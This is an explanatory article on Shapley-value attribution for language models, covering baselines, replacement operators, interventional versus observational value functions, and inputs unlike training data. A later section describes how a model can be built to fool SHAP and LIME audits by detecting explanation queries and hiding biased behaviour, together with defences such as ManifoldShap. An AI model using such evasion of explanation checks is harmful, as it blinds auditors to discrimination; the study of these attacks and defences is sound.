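# Choice of baseline and replacement in Shapley-value attribution for language models

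## How Shapley values divide credit among the parts of a prompt

The Shapley value is a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint gain among the people who produced it. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in the early 1950s. Machine-learning researchers later used it to explain predictions, treating a model's inputs as the people and its output as the gain. The practice became common after *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presented SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) and showed that six existing explanation methods share one mathematical form. Applied to a language model, the rule gives each part of a prompt a number for its share in producing the output.

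The Shapley value of a part of the prompt measures its causal effect on the model's output. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the parts of a text that led a model to write a statement from the parts that support the statement. For example, a sentence that the model misread may deserve most of the credit for a wrong answer without supporting any of it.

### Players, coalitions and scores

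A player is a unit of the prompt that receives credit, such as a word, a sentence, an instruction or a whole document. The choice of unit depends on what one wants to know; Cohen-Wang and colleagues mostly used sentences. Suppose a model that labels reviews as positive or negative receives the prompt "The film was not good". All five words could be players, but the example below uses only "not" and "good" as players and leaves "The film was" in place throughout.

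A coalition is the set of players kept in the prompt for one evaluation. Two players allow four coalitions (both, either one alone, or none), and n players allow 2ⁿ. A replacement operator is the rule that turns a coalition into an actual prompt by determining what happens to the absent players. If the operator puts reference content in place of an absent player, that content is the baseline. The score is a number taken from the model's output, such as the probability of the label "negative". The value function, v(S), is the score for the prompt that the operator produces from coalition S.

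Many scores are probabilities. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hold the model's original response fixed, run the model on a shortened context, and record how probable that response becomes. On a logarithmic scale, the contributions of the response's tokens (the word fragments a model processes) add up instead of multiplying. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) does not use Shapley values, but similarly rates a prompt token by how much including it raises the probability of a given response. For a classifier, the score is usually the probability of one label or its logit, the raw number from which the model computes that probability. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the logit.

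For models that return only text, *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) has the model write a new answer for every coalition and measures how closely it resembles the answer to the full prompt. The measure compares the words in the two answers and gives rare words more weight. It works with any model, but it is crude. "The review is positive" and "The review is negative" share most of their words, so reversing the verdict can lower the similarity score only slightly, while a harmless rewording can lower it a lot. Random decoding adds noise, since the same prompt may yield different answers.

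For agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, the natural score is success at the task, since that is what the user cares about. *What Is a Skill Worth?* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) and *SkillShapley* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) both study "skills", files of written instructions for an agent. Both measure how often the agent succeeds with only some of the instructions in place. This score is coarse. *SkillShapley* ran each version of a skill on three test cases, so v could only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

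### The formula and its four axioms

Suppose the players enter an empty prompt one at a time, in some order. Each arrival changes the score, and the change is that player's marginal contribution in that order. The Shapley value of player i is the average of its marginal contributions over all n! possible orders:

φᵢ = (1/n!) · Σ_π [ v(Pᵢ(π) ∪ {i}) − v(Pᵢ(π)) ]

Here π runs over the orders, and Pᵢ(π) is the set of players that come before i in π. The orders are used only for averaging and don't rearrange the text, so "not" stays in front of "good" whichever of them enters first.

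Many orders place the same players ahead of i, so one can also write the average as a sum over coalitions, where a coalition of s players has weight s!(n−s−1)!/n!. Each coalition size from 0 to n−1 has the same total weight, divided equally among the coalitions of that size, so very short prompts get a lot of weight. If a prompt has ten sentences, half of the weight in each sentence's credit goes to versions that keep four or fewer of the other nine.

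The formula is the only one that satisfies four axioms together:

- Efficiency: the credits add up to v(all) − v(none), the difference between the full prompt and the prompt with every player absent.
- Symmetry: two players that change the score by the same amount in every coalition receive the same credit.
- Linearity: if a score is a weighted sum of two other scores, its credits are the same weighted sum of theirs.
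- Null player: a player that never changes the score, whichever coalition it joins, receives zero.

Game theorists usually set v(none) to zero, since a team without members earns nothing. But a language model still produces some output when every player is absent from the prompt, so v(none) has to be measured, and the players share the full prompt's gain over it.

### Why one averages over coalitions

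Leave-one-out removes one player at a time from the full prompt and records the drop in the score. For n players, it needs n + 1 prompts, while the Shapley value needs 2ⁿ. But it can give overlapping players too little credit, because when one is removed, the others still supply the information they share.

When two sentences in a prompt state the same fact, and the model needs only one of them to solve the task, the score is 0 with neither sentence and 1 otherwise. Removing either sentence from the full prompt leaves the score at 1, so leave-one-out gives each sentence 0 and the gain of 1 goes unassigned. Under the Shapley formula, the first sentence added contributes 1 and the second contributes 0. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each receives 1/2.

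Now suppose the model needs both sentences, because one gives a rule and the other gives the number to which the rule applies. Removing either one eliminates the whole gain, so leave-one-out gives each sentence 1, for a total of 2, although the gain is only 1. In the Shapley calculation, the sentence that enters first contributes 0 and the one that completes the pair contributes 1, so averaging over the orders again gives each sentence 1/2.

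Testing each player alone produces the opposite errors, giving 1 to each member of the redundant pair and 0 to each member of the complementary pair. Only averaging over contexts gives the correct total for both pairs.

Shapley values give each sentence a credit of 1/2 both when two sentences are redundant, so that either is enough, and when they are complementary, so that both are needed. Someone who wants to shorten the prompt can safely cut one of the redundant sentences but neither of the complementary ones, and can't tell from the credits which case applies. Repetition also dilutes credit, so three copies of a sufficient sentence get 1/3 each, and ten copies get 1/10. Liu and colleagues raise a related worry about instructions whose steps depend on one another. Removing a middle step may make the whole procedure fail, and the step then gets a large value because the rest depends on it,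 whether or not it is useful in itself.

These patterns occur outside toy cases. Li and colleagues wrote artificial skills containing a redundant pair and a complementary pair. Leave-one-out gave the redundant pair zero and counted the complementary pair twice, while their Shapley-style values recovered the planted roles. They call the values "Shapley-style" because they allow only orders in which each unit enters after the units it depends on. They also found a redundant pair in a real skill for spreadsheet work, where removing either unit alone barely changed the score but removing both clearly lowered it.

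In the same paper, the body of the skill raised the success rate by 0.198 on a benchmark of questions about office documents. The Shapley-style credits summed to 0.188, close to that gain, while the leave-one-out credits summed to 0.875. Apart from the approximations in Li and colleagues' estimate, the close match follows from arithmetic. When the marginal contributions along any one order are added up, the intermediate scores cancel, leaving the end score minus the start score whatever the model does. The match therefore confirms that the code computes what it should, but does not show whether the credit went to the right units.

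Liu and colleagues report that leave-one-out produced many ties among instruction steps, where Shapley values told them apart. Part of this contrast comes from the coarse score, which can take only four values, so ties are to be expected when a method uses a single difference between scores. They also removed the top-ranked steps and found that success fell fastest under the Shapley ranking. They measured this fall by the mean success rate over all coalitions without the removed steps, which suits a method that also ranks by averages over coalitions. The case for Shapley values over leave-one-out rests mainly on the arithmetic of overlapping players, which is sound.

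### Sampling orders to make the sum affordable

Computing exact values soon becomes impractical as the number of players grows. Liu and colleagues had to evaluate between 512 and 2,048 versions of a skill with 9 to 11 steps, and 20 players would require more than a million. The standard remedy is to average over a random sample of orders, a method that *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (2021) traces back to 1960. Each order of n players requires at most n + 1 prompts and, as Li and colleagues point out, yields a marginal contribution for every player. Two hundred orders of 20 players thus require at most 4,200 prompts. The same coalitions recur, so storing their scores, as *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) recommends, reduces the number of evaluations further.

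Some methods with Shapley in their name compute a different average. TokenSHAP (Horovicz and Goldshmidt) samples coalitions, averages the score over those that contain a token, and subtracts the average over those that do not. Applied to all 2ⁿ coalitions, this calculation weights every coalition equally and gives the Banzhaf value. The Banzhaf value equals the Shapley value for two players, but with three or more it generally differs, and the credits need not add up to the total gain. At its lowest sampling setting, TokenSHAP uses only prompts that lack exactly one token, so it ranks tokens just as leave-one-out does and fails in the same way when tokens are redundant. Two papers that both report "Shapley values" for a prompt may therefore disagree even if they replace missing tokens in the same way.

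### A worked example: "The film was not good"

In the earlier film review, the players are "not" and "good", and the score is the probability of the label "negative". The replacement operator is deletion. The scores in the table are invented for illustration.

| Players kept | Prompt after deletion | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| "not" and "good" | The film was not good | 0.90 |
| "not" | The film was not | 0.60 |
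| "good" | The film was good | 0.05 |
| none | The film was | 0.50 |

There are two orders. If "not" enters first, it raises the score from 0.50 to 0.60, a contribution of 0.10, and "good" then raises it from 0.60 to 0.90, a contribution of 0.30. If "good" enters first, it lowers the score from 0.50 to 0.05, a contribution of −0.45, and "not" then raises it from 0.05 to 0.90, a contribution of 0.85. The averages are:

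φ(not) = (0.10 + 0.85) / 2 = 0.475

φ(good) = (−0.45 + 0.30) / 2 = −0.075

The Shapley values sum to 0.40, which is 0.90 − 0.50, as efficiency requires. Leave-one-out would give "not" 0.85 and "good" 0.30, which sum to 1.15 even though the gain is only 0.40. It would also give "good" a positive value, while its Shapley value is negative.

The credit for "good" is small because the word has two opposite effects that nearly cancel. On its own it pushes the label strongly towards "positive", and after "not" it pushes the other way. A null player always gets zero credit, but a word that changes the output a great deal in every context can also get a credit near zero.

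The scale of the score also affects how credit is divided. With the natural logarithm of the same four probabilities, "not" receives about 1.54 and "good" about −0.95. The signs stay the same, but the size of the credit for "good" rises from about a sixth of that for "not" to more than three fifths. This is because differences in logarithms reflect ratios, and the drop from 0.50 to 0.05 is tenfold.

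Only one of the four scores in the table, 0.90, comes from the original prompt. The other three depend on how the missing words were replaced, and here they were simply deleted. Another replacement operator would produce different prompts, and the credit would change with their scores. If the prompt that keeps only "not" scored 0.80 instead of 0.60, 0.10 of credit would move from "good" to "not". If the prompt that keeps neither word scored 0.70 instead of 0.50, each word would lose 0.10. With n players, the replacement operator affects all but one of the 2ⁿ scores.

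Four kinds of operator are open to someone who wants to take "not" out of the sentence:

- Deletion removes the word and closes the gap: "The film was good".
- A fixed filler puts the same neutral text or marker into every gap: "The film was ___ good".
- Sampled infill has a language model write something that fits the gap: "The film was really good".
- Paraphrase puts a rewording where the original words stood: "The film was hardly good".

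When Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP, they noted that most models cannot handle arbitrary patterns of missing inputs, so they used the model's expected output given the remaining inputs. Shapley regression values, an older method that they included in their framework, avoided the problem by training a new model for every subset of inputs, which would take far too much computation for a large language model. Researchers have since used three definitions of v: the interventional, observational and single-baseline values.

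The Shapley axioms do not determine which input should stand in for a prompt with parts absent. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one set of credits satisfies their axioms, but the proof assumes a rule for constructing that input has already been chosen. A different rule can give a different set of credits, which is also unique under that rule and satisfies the same axioms. Sarpong and Commey therefore call the value function "often the most consequential modelling choice" in Shapley-value attribution.

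## Interventional, observational and single-baseline value functions

A definition of v(S) has to specify what fills the places of the absent players. Write x for the input under explanation, f(x) for its score, x_S for the part of x that belongs to the kept players, and A for the set of absent players. Let x′ be a baseline and X a random input from some distribution, such as the training data. The three value functions are:

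- Baseline: v(S) = f(x_S, x′_A)
- Interventional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_A) ]
- Observational: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_A) | X_S = x_S ]

E stands for the average over random draws. The condition after the bar restricts the draws to inputs whose kept part equals x_S.

Suppose a bank's model scores loan applicants on income and savings, and the coalition contains only a high earner's income. The single-baseline value is the model's score when that income is paired with one reference applicant's savings. The interventional value is the average score when it is paired with the savings of randomly chosen applicants, including poor ones. The observational value averages only over the savings of people with the same income, who tend to have more saved than applicants overall.

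The single-baseline value function measures how the score changes as the input moves from one particular alternative to the actual input. The interventional value is the average output if someone set the kept features and let the others vary as usual. The observational value is the best guess at the model's output given only the kept features.

Each formula goes by several names. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call the interventional version Random Baseline Shapley and the observational version Conditional Expectations Shapley. Other papers use "marginal" or "off-manifold" for interventional, and "conditional" or "on-manifold" for observational. Both versions start from the average score when every feature is absent and end at the actual score when all are present, so they can differ only in how they divide the same total among the features.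 If the features are independent, both versions divide it the same way, because the features that are present give no information about those that are absent.

### Interventional credit as an average over baselines

The interventional value averages f(x_S, x′_A) over many baselines x′. Shapley values are linear in v, so the credits average in the same way. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, write this for a set D of baselines as

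φ(f, x) = (1/|D|) · Σ φ(f, x, xᵇ)

where the sum runs over the baselines xᵇ in D. One can therefore compute baseline Shapley values against each baseline in turn and average the results.

Computing attributions against the average baseline can give a different result from averaging the attributions over individual baselines, unless the model is linear. Suppose a model multiplies two features, f = x1·x2, and (0,0) and (1,1) are equally common in the data. For the input (1,1), the total credit is 1 against the baseline (0,0) and 0 against (1,1), an average of 1/2. Against the average baseline (1/2, 1/2), where the model outputs 1/4, the total credit is 3/4.

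Drawing each baseline whole can also give a different result from drawing it feature by feature. Sundararajan and Najmi show this with the same product model. The average score is 1/2 with whole baselines, but drawing the two features separately also produces (0,1) and (1,0), which lowers the average to 1/4. Whole draws fit the interventional formula, because intervening on the kept features gives no reason to break the dependence among the absent ones.

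A feature whose value matches a single baseline gets no credit. Chen and colleagues saw the effect of this in an image classifier. With an all-black image as the baseline, black pixels received little credit even where they mattered, but they received much more when 1,000 random training images served as baselines. The same paper examines a model's predicted risk of death for a 74-year-old man. When he was compared with the general population, his age and sex got much of the credit. When he was compared with other older men, sex got none, age got less, and physical activity got more. Both attributions are correct, but they explain his risk relative to different groups.

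### Two features that are always equal

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a small example where the interventional and observational formulas produce different results. Two features, X1 and X2, are always equal, and each is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2, so only the inputs (0,0) and (1,1) occur. The model outputs the first feature, f = x1, and ignores the second. The input to be explained is (1,1).

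| Features kept | Interventional v | Observational v |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| X1 | 1 | 1 |
| X2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| X1 and X2 | 1 | 1 |

Only the row for X2 differs. The observational value is 1 because X1 must be 1 whenever X2 is 1. The interventional value is an average over X1 drawn as 0 or 1 with equal probability, regardless of X2.

Under the interventional value, X1 adds 1/2 whether it enters first or second, and X2 adds nothing, so the credits are (1/2, 0). Under the observational value, whichever feature enters first adds 1/2 and the other adds nothing, so the credits are (1/4, 1/4). The baseline (0,0) gives credits of (1, 0) and the baseline (1,1) gives (0, 0). Their mean is (1/2, 0), which matches the interventional result.

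A model that agrees with this one on (0,0) and (1,1), but outputs a on (1,0) and b on (0,1), has interventional credits of (1 + a − b)/4 for X1 and (1 − a + b)/4 for X2. The original model has a = 1 and b = 0. A model that uses only X2 has a = 0 and b = 1, so its credits are (0, 1/2). The observational credits are (1/4, 1/4) for all of these models. The disagreement therefore comes entirely from the model's output on two inputs that never occur.

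### Does a feature the model ignores deserve zero?

The observational formula gives X2 a credit of 1/4, though the model never uses it. Sundararajan and Najmi say this violates an axiom they call Dummy, which requires zero credit for a feature if changing it never changes f, whatever values the other features take. They found the same violation in a linear model of diabetes progression, where seven of the ten features had no effect on the output but still received credit under the observational formula.

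But the null-player axiom of game theory applies to v, and adding X2 to the empty coalition raises the observational v from 1/2 to 1. X2 is therefore not a null player in that game, as Janzing and colleagues point out, even though it is irrelevant to f. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) likewise says that observational credits satisfy Shapley's original axioms and break only the one that Sundararajan and Najmi added. So the two sides agree on the mathematics but disagree about whether the null-player axiom should hold for f as well as for v.

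No rule can satisfy both Dummy and efficiency without running the model on inputs that never occur. The models f = x1 and f = x2 have the same output on every input that occurs, so a rule that uses only those inputs must give both models the same credits. Dummy requires zero credit for X2 under f = x1 and for X1 under f = x2. Both credits would then have to be zero, but efficiency requires them to sum to 1/2.

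Sundararajan and Najmi also say that observational credits violate linearity, but I think that objection would need a fixed set of players to succeed.

In their example, the feature y receives 22.5 for the model y² when it is the only player, but the credits stop adding up once x is also a player. If both features are players throughout, the credits add up, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

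The example does show that observational credits depend on the list of players. Chen, Janizek and colleagues found the same dependence in a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index as a player, it received credit although the model does not use it, and the relative importance of the other four fell.

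Sundararajan and Najmi recommend baseline Shapley instead. They prove that, under minor technical conditions, it is the only method that satisfies linearity, Dummy, symmetry and two further axioms. The first is that a feature's credit doesn't depend on its units, so a temperature gets the same credit in Celsius as in Fahrenheit. The second is that if raising a feature never lowers the score, raising it never lowers its credit. These axioms have no obvious meaning for a prompt, because words have no units and no order from low to high. The theorem also takes the baseline as given, so it doesn't show how to choose one.

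They also show that, for any input and baseline, some distribution brings observational credits arbitrarily close to baseline Shapley credits. In one such distribution, each feature independently takes its baseline value almost always and the input's value very rarely, so conditioning on the kept features leaves the others almost always at the baseline. Choosing a formula therefore partly means choosing which distribution of inputs to assume.

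### The causal argument for the interventional value

Janzing and colleagues rely on Judea Pearl's distinction between observing a value and setting it. Observing that someone has a high income suggests that they also have high savings, but typing a high income into a form doesn't change the savings field. Pearl's notation for setting features by hand is do(X_S = x_S).

People's incomes and savings may well influence each other, but the numbers entered into a model do not. If someone sets some of the entries, the rest keep their usual joint distribution, and so

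E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ] = E[ f(x_S, X_A) ]

The right-hand side is the interventional value. Lundberg and Lee's theory defined v observationally, and the SHAP software used the interventional value as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the theory was mistaken and that the interventional value is the right quantity.

The derivation is sound if the question is what happens when someone changes the model's input, but it cannot show that this is the right question. The paper's experiments do not show this either. They used linear models, defined the correct credit for a feature as its coefficient times its difference from the mean, and found that observational credits did not match this value. For a linear model, the interventional formula gives exactly this value by algebra, so the test is circular.

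The conclusion also depends on the causal diagram. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) applies the do-operator to real-world features, which can affect one another. The resulting credits equal the interventional ones if a common cause links two features, and the observational ones if the features influence each other in a cycle. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) accordingly treats the formula of Janzing and colleagues as a special case.

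A prompt fits that special case well, because a user can edit one sentence without changing the others. But the formula also requires a usual distribution for the absent parts, and the causal argument does not provide one.

### The argument for conditioning

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, want v(S) to be the best estimate of the model's output given only the kept features. The conditional average is the natural choice because it minimizes expected squared error. On this view, drawing the absent features independently of the kept ones is a shortcut that can give very wrong explanations when features are correlated, and the paper offers better approximations. Its tests measure accuracy against the observational credits, and Janzing and colleagues' tests measure it against the interventional ones, so neither set of tests can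 decide between the definitions.

*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) makes a stronger case. When features are tied together, as X1 and X2 are above, one can rewrite a model in many ways without changing its output on any real input. These rewrites never change the observational credits, but they can change the interventional ones, so a developer could use a rewrite to hide a model's dependence on a sensitive attribute.

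Suppose a person's job title always matches their sex. If a model uses only the job title, the interventional value function gives sex zero credit, even though the model treats men and women exactly as a model that uses sex directly would. Frye and colleagues consider this zero misleading. Sundararajan and Najmi draw the opposite conclusion from a similar case, in which a fairness rule forbids a model to use a feature and the model complies. Giving that feature positive credit would wrongly suggest that the model broke the rule.

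Supporters of interventional and observational value functions worry about different errors, and both are right. A model can rely on a proxy for sex even when sex gets zero interventional credit. But positive observational credit for sex doesn't show that the model discriminates, since sex would also earn credit by correlating with a feature that the model uses for good reason. Observational credits also can't show whether the model uses the job title or sex, because they are (1/4, 1/4) in both cases.

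Frye and colleagues also work out what observational credit becomes when the model is very good. If f(x) is the true probability of an outcome y given x, averaging over the absent features leaves

v(S) = p(y | x_S)

which is the true probability of the outcome given the kept features. They checked this on survey data, using a random forest that predicted whether people had taken LSD from their use of ten other drugs. They also trained a separate forest for each of the 1,024 coalitions and computed Shapley values from the accuracy of those forests. The results agreed with the observational credits of the single forest. This is good news for someone who wants to learn about drug use. For someone who wants to learn about the model it is less welcome, because f no longer appears in the formula.

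### Letting the purpose decide

Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that the right formula depends on whether one wants to understand the model or the data. They describe interventional credit as "true to the model" and observational credit as "true to the data".

"True to the Model or True to the Data?" illustrates the first option with people who have been refused a loan and want to know what to change. A logistic regression was trained on data from a lending site. Each applicant's features were ranked by credit, and up to ten of them were set to the average, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much faster under the interventional ranking than under the observational one. This result was nearly guaranteed, because interventional credit in a logistic regression is the change in log odds from setting a feature to its average, so the ranking and the test measure the same thing.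 The experiment is best read as an illustration of which question the interventional formula answers.

They used gene activity measured in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Observational credit recovered more of the 40 genes because it gave some credit to genes the Lasso had dropped. But interventional credit did about as well once they replaced the Lasso with an elastic net, a linear model that spreads weight over correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while estimating the observational credits took six hours. Someone who wants to explain a particular language model can't replace it in this way, because they would then be explaining a different model.

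Their criterion is the most useful one in the dispute. It implies that the loan applicant should prefer the interventional formula, but it doesn't specify which distribution or baseline to use with it.

Other value functions fall between the interventional and observational ones. In *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) multiply the baseline value by the probability density of the input on which it is computed, so that improbable inputs contribute little. Taufiq and colleagues keep the intervention but average only over inputs inside a chosen region, such as where data occur. They object that Yeh and colleagues' credits explain the product of the model and the density rather than the model itself.

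In the two-feature example, both proposals give (1/4, 1/4) if the region contains only the inputs that occur and the baseline is (0,0). They have the limitation described above, because without the inputs (1,0) and (0,1), nothing shows which of the two features the model uses.

Later accounts sometimes get the positions wrong. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists Aas et al. and Frye et al. under the interventional approach and Sundararajan and Najmi under the observational one, which is the reverse of what they argued. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) first describes interventional values as crediting only the features the model uses, then says much the same of conditional values. SHAP probably added to the confusion, because it was defined observationally but usually computed interventionally.

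### From features to words

Nearly all of this work concerns tabular data or images. In text, a coalition might leave out "not" from "The film was not good".

| Rule | What takes the place of "not" | A possible prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | one fixed piece of text | The film was ___ good |
| Interventional | text drawn without regard to the kept words | The film was Tuesday good |
| Observational | text drawn to suit the kept words | The film was really good |
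| Deletion | nothing | The film was good |

The interventional value function uses replacements that don't depend on the kept words, but one still has to decide where those replacements come from. In a table, "age" means the same thing in every row, but the fourth word of one prompt has no particular relation to the fourth word of another. One could draw words by their overall frequency or take them from the same position in other prompts, and the two choices may give different attributions. The interventional value function is better suited to prompts with fixed slots. If a system inserts a retrieved document into a template, one can replace it with a document retrieved for another question, and the prompt still resembles one the system might produce.

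The observational value needs a probability distribution over the missing words given the kept ones, which counting matches in a collection of texts won't provide. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if every feature value of an input is unique in the data, all features get equal credit, whatever the model does. Keeping any one feature leaves only the input itself as a match, so the first feature to enter gets all the credit, and averaging over orders makes the shares equal. Long sentences are nearly always unique, so treating sentences as players would cause this problem. In practice, a language model has to estimate the distribution.

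Replacements drawn to fit the kept words can also restore the removed word. The film review scored 0.90 with "not" and 0.05 without it. Suppose one draw in ten puts "not" back and the other nine score 0.05. The average is then 0.135, and about 0.04 of credit moves from "not" to "good". More credit moves when the context implies the missing words more strongly.

The same mechanism produces a textual version of the two-feature example when a prompt states a date twice and the model uses only the first mention. If the first mention is removed and the second is kept, a good infill restores the date from the second. The second mention then receives credit because the infill relies on it, even though the model doesn't use it.

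Frye and colleagues' result about very good models applies here too. If the score is the probability of a response, and both the model and the infill match the true statistics of text, v(S) is the probability of that response given the kept words. The credit then describes the language and would be the same for any equally good model, so it is least informative about the model where the model is most accurate. Users often want an attribution because the model has made a mistake, and then they want to know how what the model did with the text differs from what the text implies.

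The Dummy axiom constrains attributions less for text than for tables. It applies to a feature only if changing that feature never alters the output, and hardly any word in a prompt meets that condition exactly. The practical concern is that observational value functions can give substantial credit to words that barely affect the output but are easy to predict from words that do.

Deletion fits neither the interventional nor the observational formula, because it draws no replacement from a distribution and it shortens the input. Both formulas assume an input of fixed length with every position filled. Deletion does fit the baseline formula if the empty string is allowed as a value for each player and is chosen as the baseline. The reference input is then the prompt that remains after all players are deleted, and the guarantees of baseline Shapley that make sense for words still hold. This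 definition is legitimate, but it requires a decision about what absence means, which people skip when they report deletion-based credits as interventional or observational Shapley values.

### Any string is a legal input

Frye and colleagues assume that a model is undefined on partial input. This is true of a classifier that requires ten input fields, but a language model can score any sequence of tokens that fits in its context window.

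The value v(S) therefore exists for every coalition under every replacement operator, and computing it doesn't require retraining the model. The interventional question also becomes practical, because anyone can send the altered prompt and record the output. Since people do send fragments, misspellings and pasted scraps, the line between possible and impossible inputs is less sharp for text than in the two-feature example.

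Knowing which strings are legal inputs does not settle which one should stand for a prompt with a missing word. "The film was good" and "The film was Tuesday good" are both legal, and they may get quite different scores. We also can't assume that the score on a strange prompt helps explain the score on the ordinary one. The function f = x1 had a definite output at the legal input (1,0), but the dispute was over whether that output should count towards an explanation of (1,1). With a prompt, the corresponding worry is that the score may change because the altered text is odd, not because the word is missing.

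## Inputs unlike the model's data

An off-manifold input is unlike anything in the data distribution the model is meant to handle. Training does not specifically prepare a model to respond sensibly to such inputs, but a Shapley calculation can produce many of them. When assigning credit, the calculation treats their scores the same way as those of ordinary inputs.

### Changing an output that nobody sees

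In the two-feature example, X1 and X2 are always equal and the model outputs f = x1. Suppose someone adds 2 to the output at (1,0) and leaves the other three outputs unchanged. Since (1,0) never occurs, the new model matches the old one on all real data.

| Features kept | Interventional v, old model | Interventional v, new model | Observational v, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
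| X1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| X2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| X1 and X2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When only X1 is kept, the interventional formula draws X2 as 0 or 1 with equal probability and averages the outputs 3 and 1, so v rises from 1 to 2. X1 now adds 3/2 if it enters first and 1/2 if it enters second, for an average credit of 1. X2 adds nothing if it enters first and subtracts 1 if it enters second, for an average credit of −1/2. The interventional credits at (1,1) have changed from (1/2, 0) to (1, −1/2), although the output at (1,1) is the same. They still sum to 1/2, so checking the total does not reveal the change. The observational formula never uses the model's output at (1,0), so its credits stay at (1/4, 1/4).

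A different change at (1,0) could produce any other two credits that sum to 1/2. The distortion is smaller if the output must be a probability, because both unseen outputs then lie between 0 and 1, and together they can move X1's credit only between 0 and 1/2. Log-probabilities, a common score for language models, have no lower limit, so one strange prompt that makes the response nearly impossible can outweigh many ordinary prompts.

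### Hiding a feature on purpose

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, turned this weakness into an attack. (LIME is another method that explains a prediction by altering the input many times.) They built a check that sends inputs that look real to a biased classifier and inputs that look generated by an explanation method to a harmless one. Real people get the biased decisions, while the explanation largely describes the harmless classifier. The attack works only as well as the check can tell the two kinds of input apart.

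Prompts with missing words are often easy to recognise. A language model may react to the gaps themselves, for example by asking what the user meant, even if nobody intended it to. The Shapley values would then reflect both the behaviour that produced the original response and behaviour that occurs only because words are missing.

### Giving improbable inputs less weight

One repair is the joint-baseline value function of Yeh and colleagues:

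v(S) = f(x_S, x′_A) · p(x_S, x′_A)

Here p is the probability density of the input. In the two-feature example p(1,0) is zero, so the altered output has no effect.

Yeh and colleagues prove that the joint-baseline value function is the only one that satisfies their list of axioms. One axiom requires robustness, meaning that if the difference between two models' outputs, multiplied by the input's density, is at most ε for every input, their values v(S) may differ by at most a fixed multiple of ε. Another requires that a feature which affects neither the model nor the density not affect v(S). This is weaker than the Dummy axiom, which requires zero credit for every feature the model ignores. The joint-baseline value function can give credit to an ignored feature if that feature affects the density, so it doesn't suit someone who wants credit to reflect the model alone.

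The credits also sum to f(x)p(x) − f(x′)p(x′) instead of the change in the model's score. Taufiq and colleagues give an example with two independent, normally distributed features and the model f = exp(x₁²/2). The density contains the factor exp(−x₁²/2), which cancels the model, so the product f(x)p(x) depends only on x₂. When credits are averaged over random baselines, the method therefore gives x₁ zero credit, although x₁ is the only feature the model uses.

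Joint-baseline credits have a further problem with scores such as log-probabilities. Adding a constant to every score changes these credits, because the density multiplies the constant too. Ordinary Shapley values depend only on differences between scores, so they stay the same. A nonsensical prompt has a density near zero, and multiplying its log-probability by that density gives a value near 0. A log-probability of 0 means that the response is certain, so the prompt would count as one that guarantees it.

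Yeh and colleagues estimate the density by training a classifier to tell real inputs from noise and converting its output into a density. On images from 50 ImageNet classes, training took 74 seconds, compared with 2,976 seconds for a surrogate model that estimates observational values. The classifier needs a set of real inputs to train on.

### Excluding them altogether

ManifoldShap, the method of Taufiq and colleagues, keeps the interventional draws but throws out those that fall outside a chosen region Z. If g is 1 inside the region and 0 outside, and features don't affect one another inside the input form, the value function is

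v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_A) · g(x_S, X_A) ] / E[ g(x_S, X_A) ]

The region might contain every input whose density exceeds some threshold, or it might be the smallest set of inputs that holds, say, 99.9% of the data. The model's behaviour outside the region then has no effect on v(S), and changing the model's output by at most δ inside the region changes v(S) by at most δ. A smaller region protects against more kinds of manipulation, but it discards more of the draws, so the credit moves further from the effect of setting a feature. As the region grows, the credit approaches the ordinary interventional credit and has the same weakness.

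Taufiq and colleagues tested the method on two normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.85. The correct output was X1. They then added 5·X2 to the model's output, but only outside a region holding 99.9% of the data. The table gives the share of 500 inputs for which each method ranked X2, the irrelevant feature, above X1.

| Value function | Original model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
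| Interventional | 0% | more than 50% |
| ManifoldShap | 4% | about 10% |

On the original model, observational credit ranked X2 first for more than 30% of inputs, and a joint-baseline method did so for about 20%. ManifoldShap was much more stable than the interventional formula but lost some causal accuracy, as the 4% shows. If its region had exactly matched the one where the model was unaltered, the 10% should also have been 4%, apart from sampling error. The difference probably reflects errors in estimating the region. Taufiq and colleagues took the interventional credit of the original model as the correct answer, so the 30% is evidence against observational credit only if one already accepts that standard.

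ManifoldShap was tested against the attack of Slack and colleagues on two datasets about crime, using a classifier that relied only on race. It never ranked the decoy features first, while the interventional formula often did. However, the same detector defined the region for ManifoldShap and decided where the attack changed the model. The defender therefore had the attacker's exact boundary, which is unlikely outside an experiment.

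### Observational credit is open to manipulation too

The change at (1,0) did not affect observational credit because that input has zero probability. Yeh and colleagues show that observational credit has no such protection against changes at inputs that are rare but possible. The formula averages over inputs that share the kept features, so if those features are rare, a few inputs can dominate the average.

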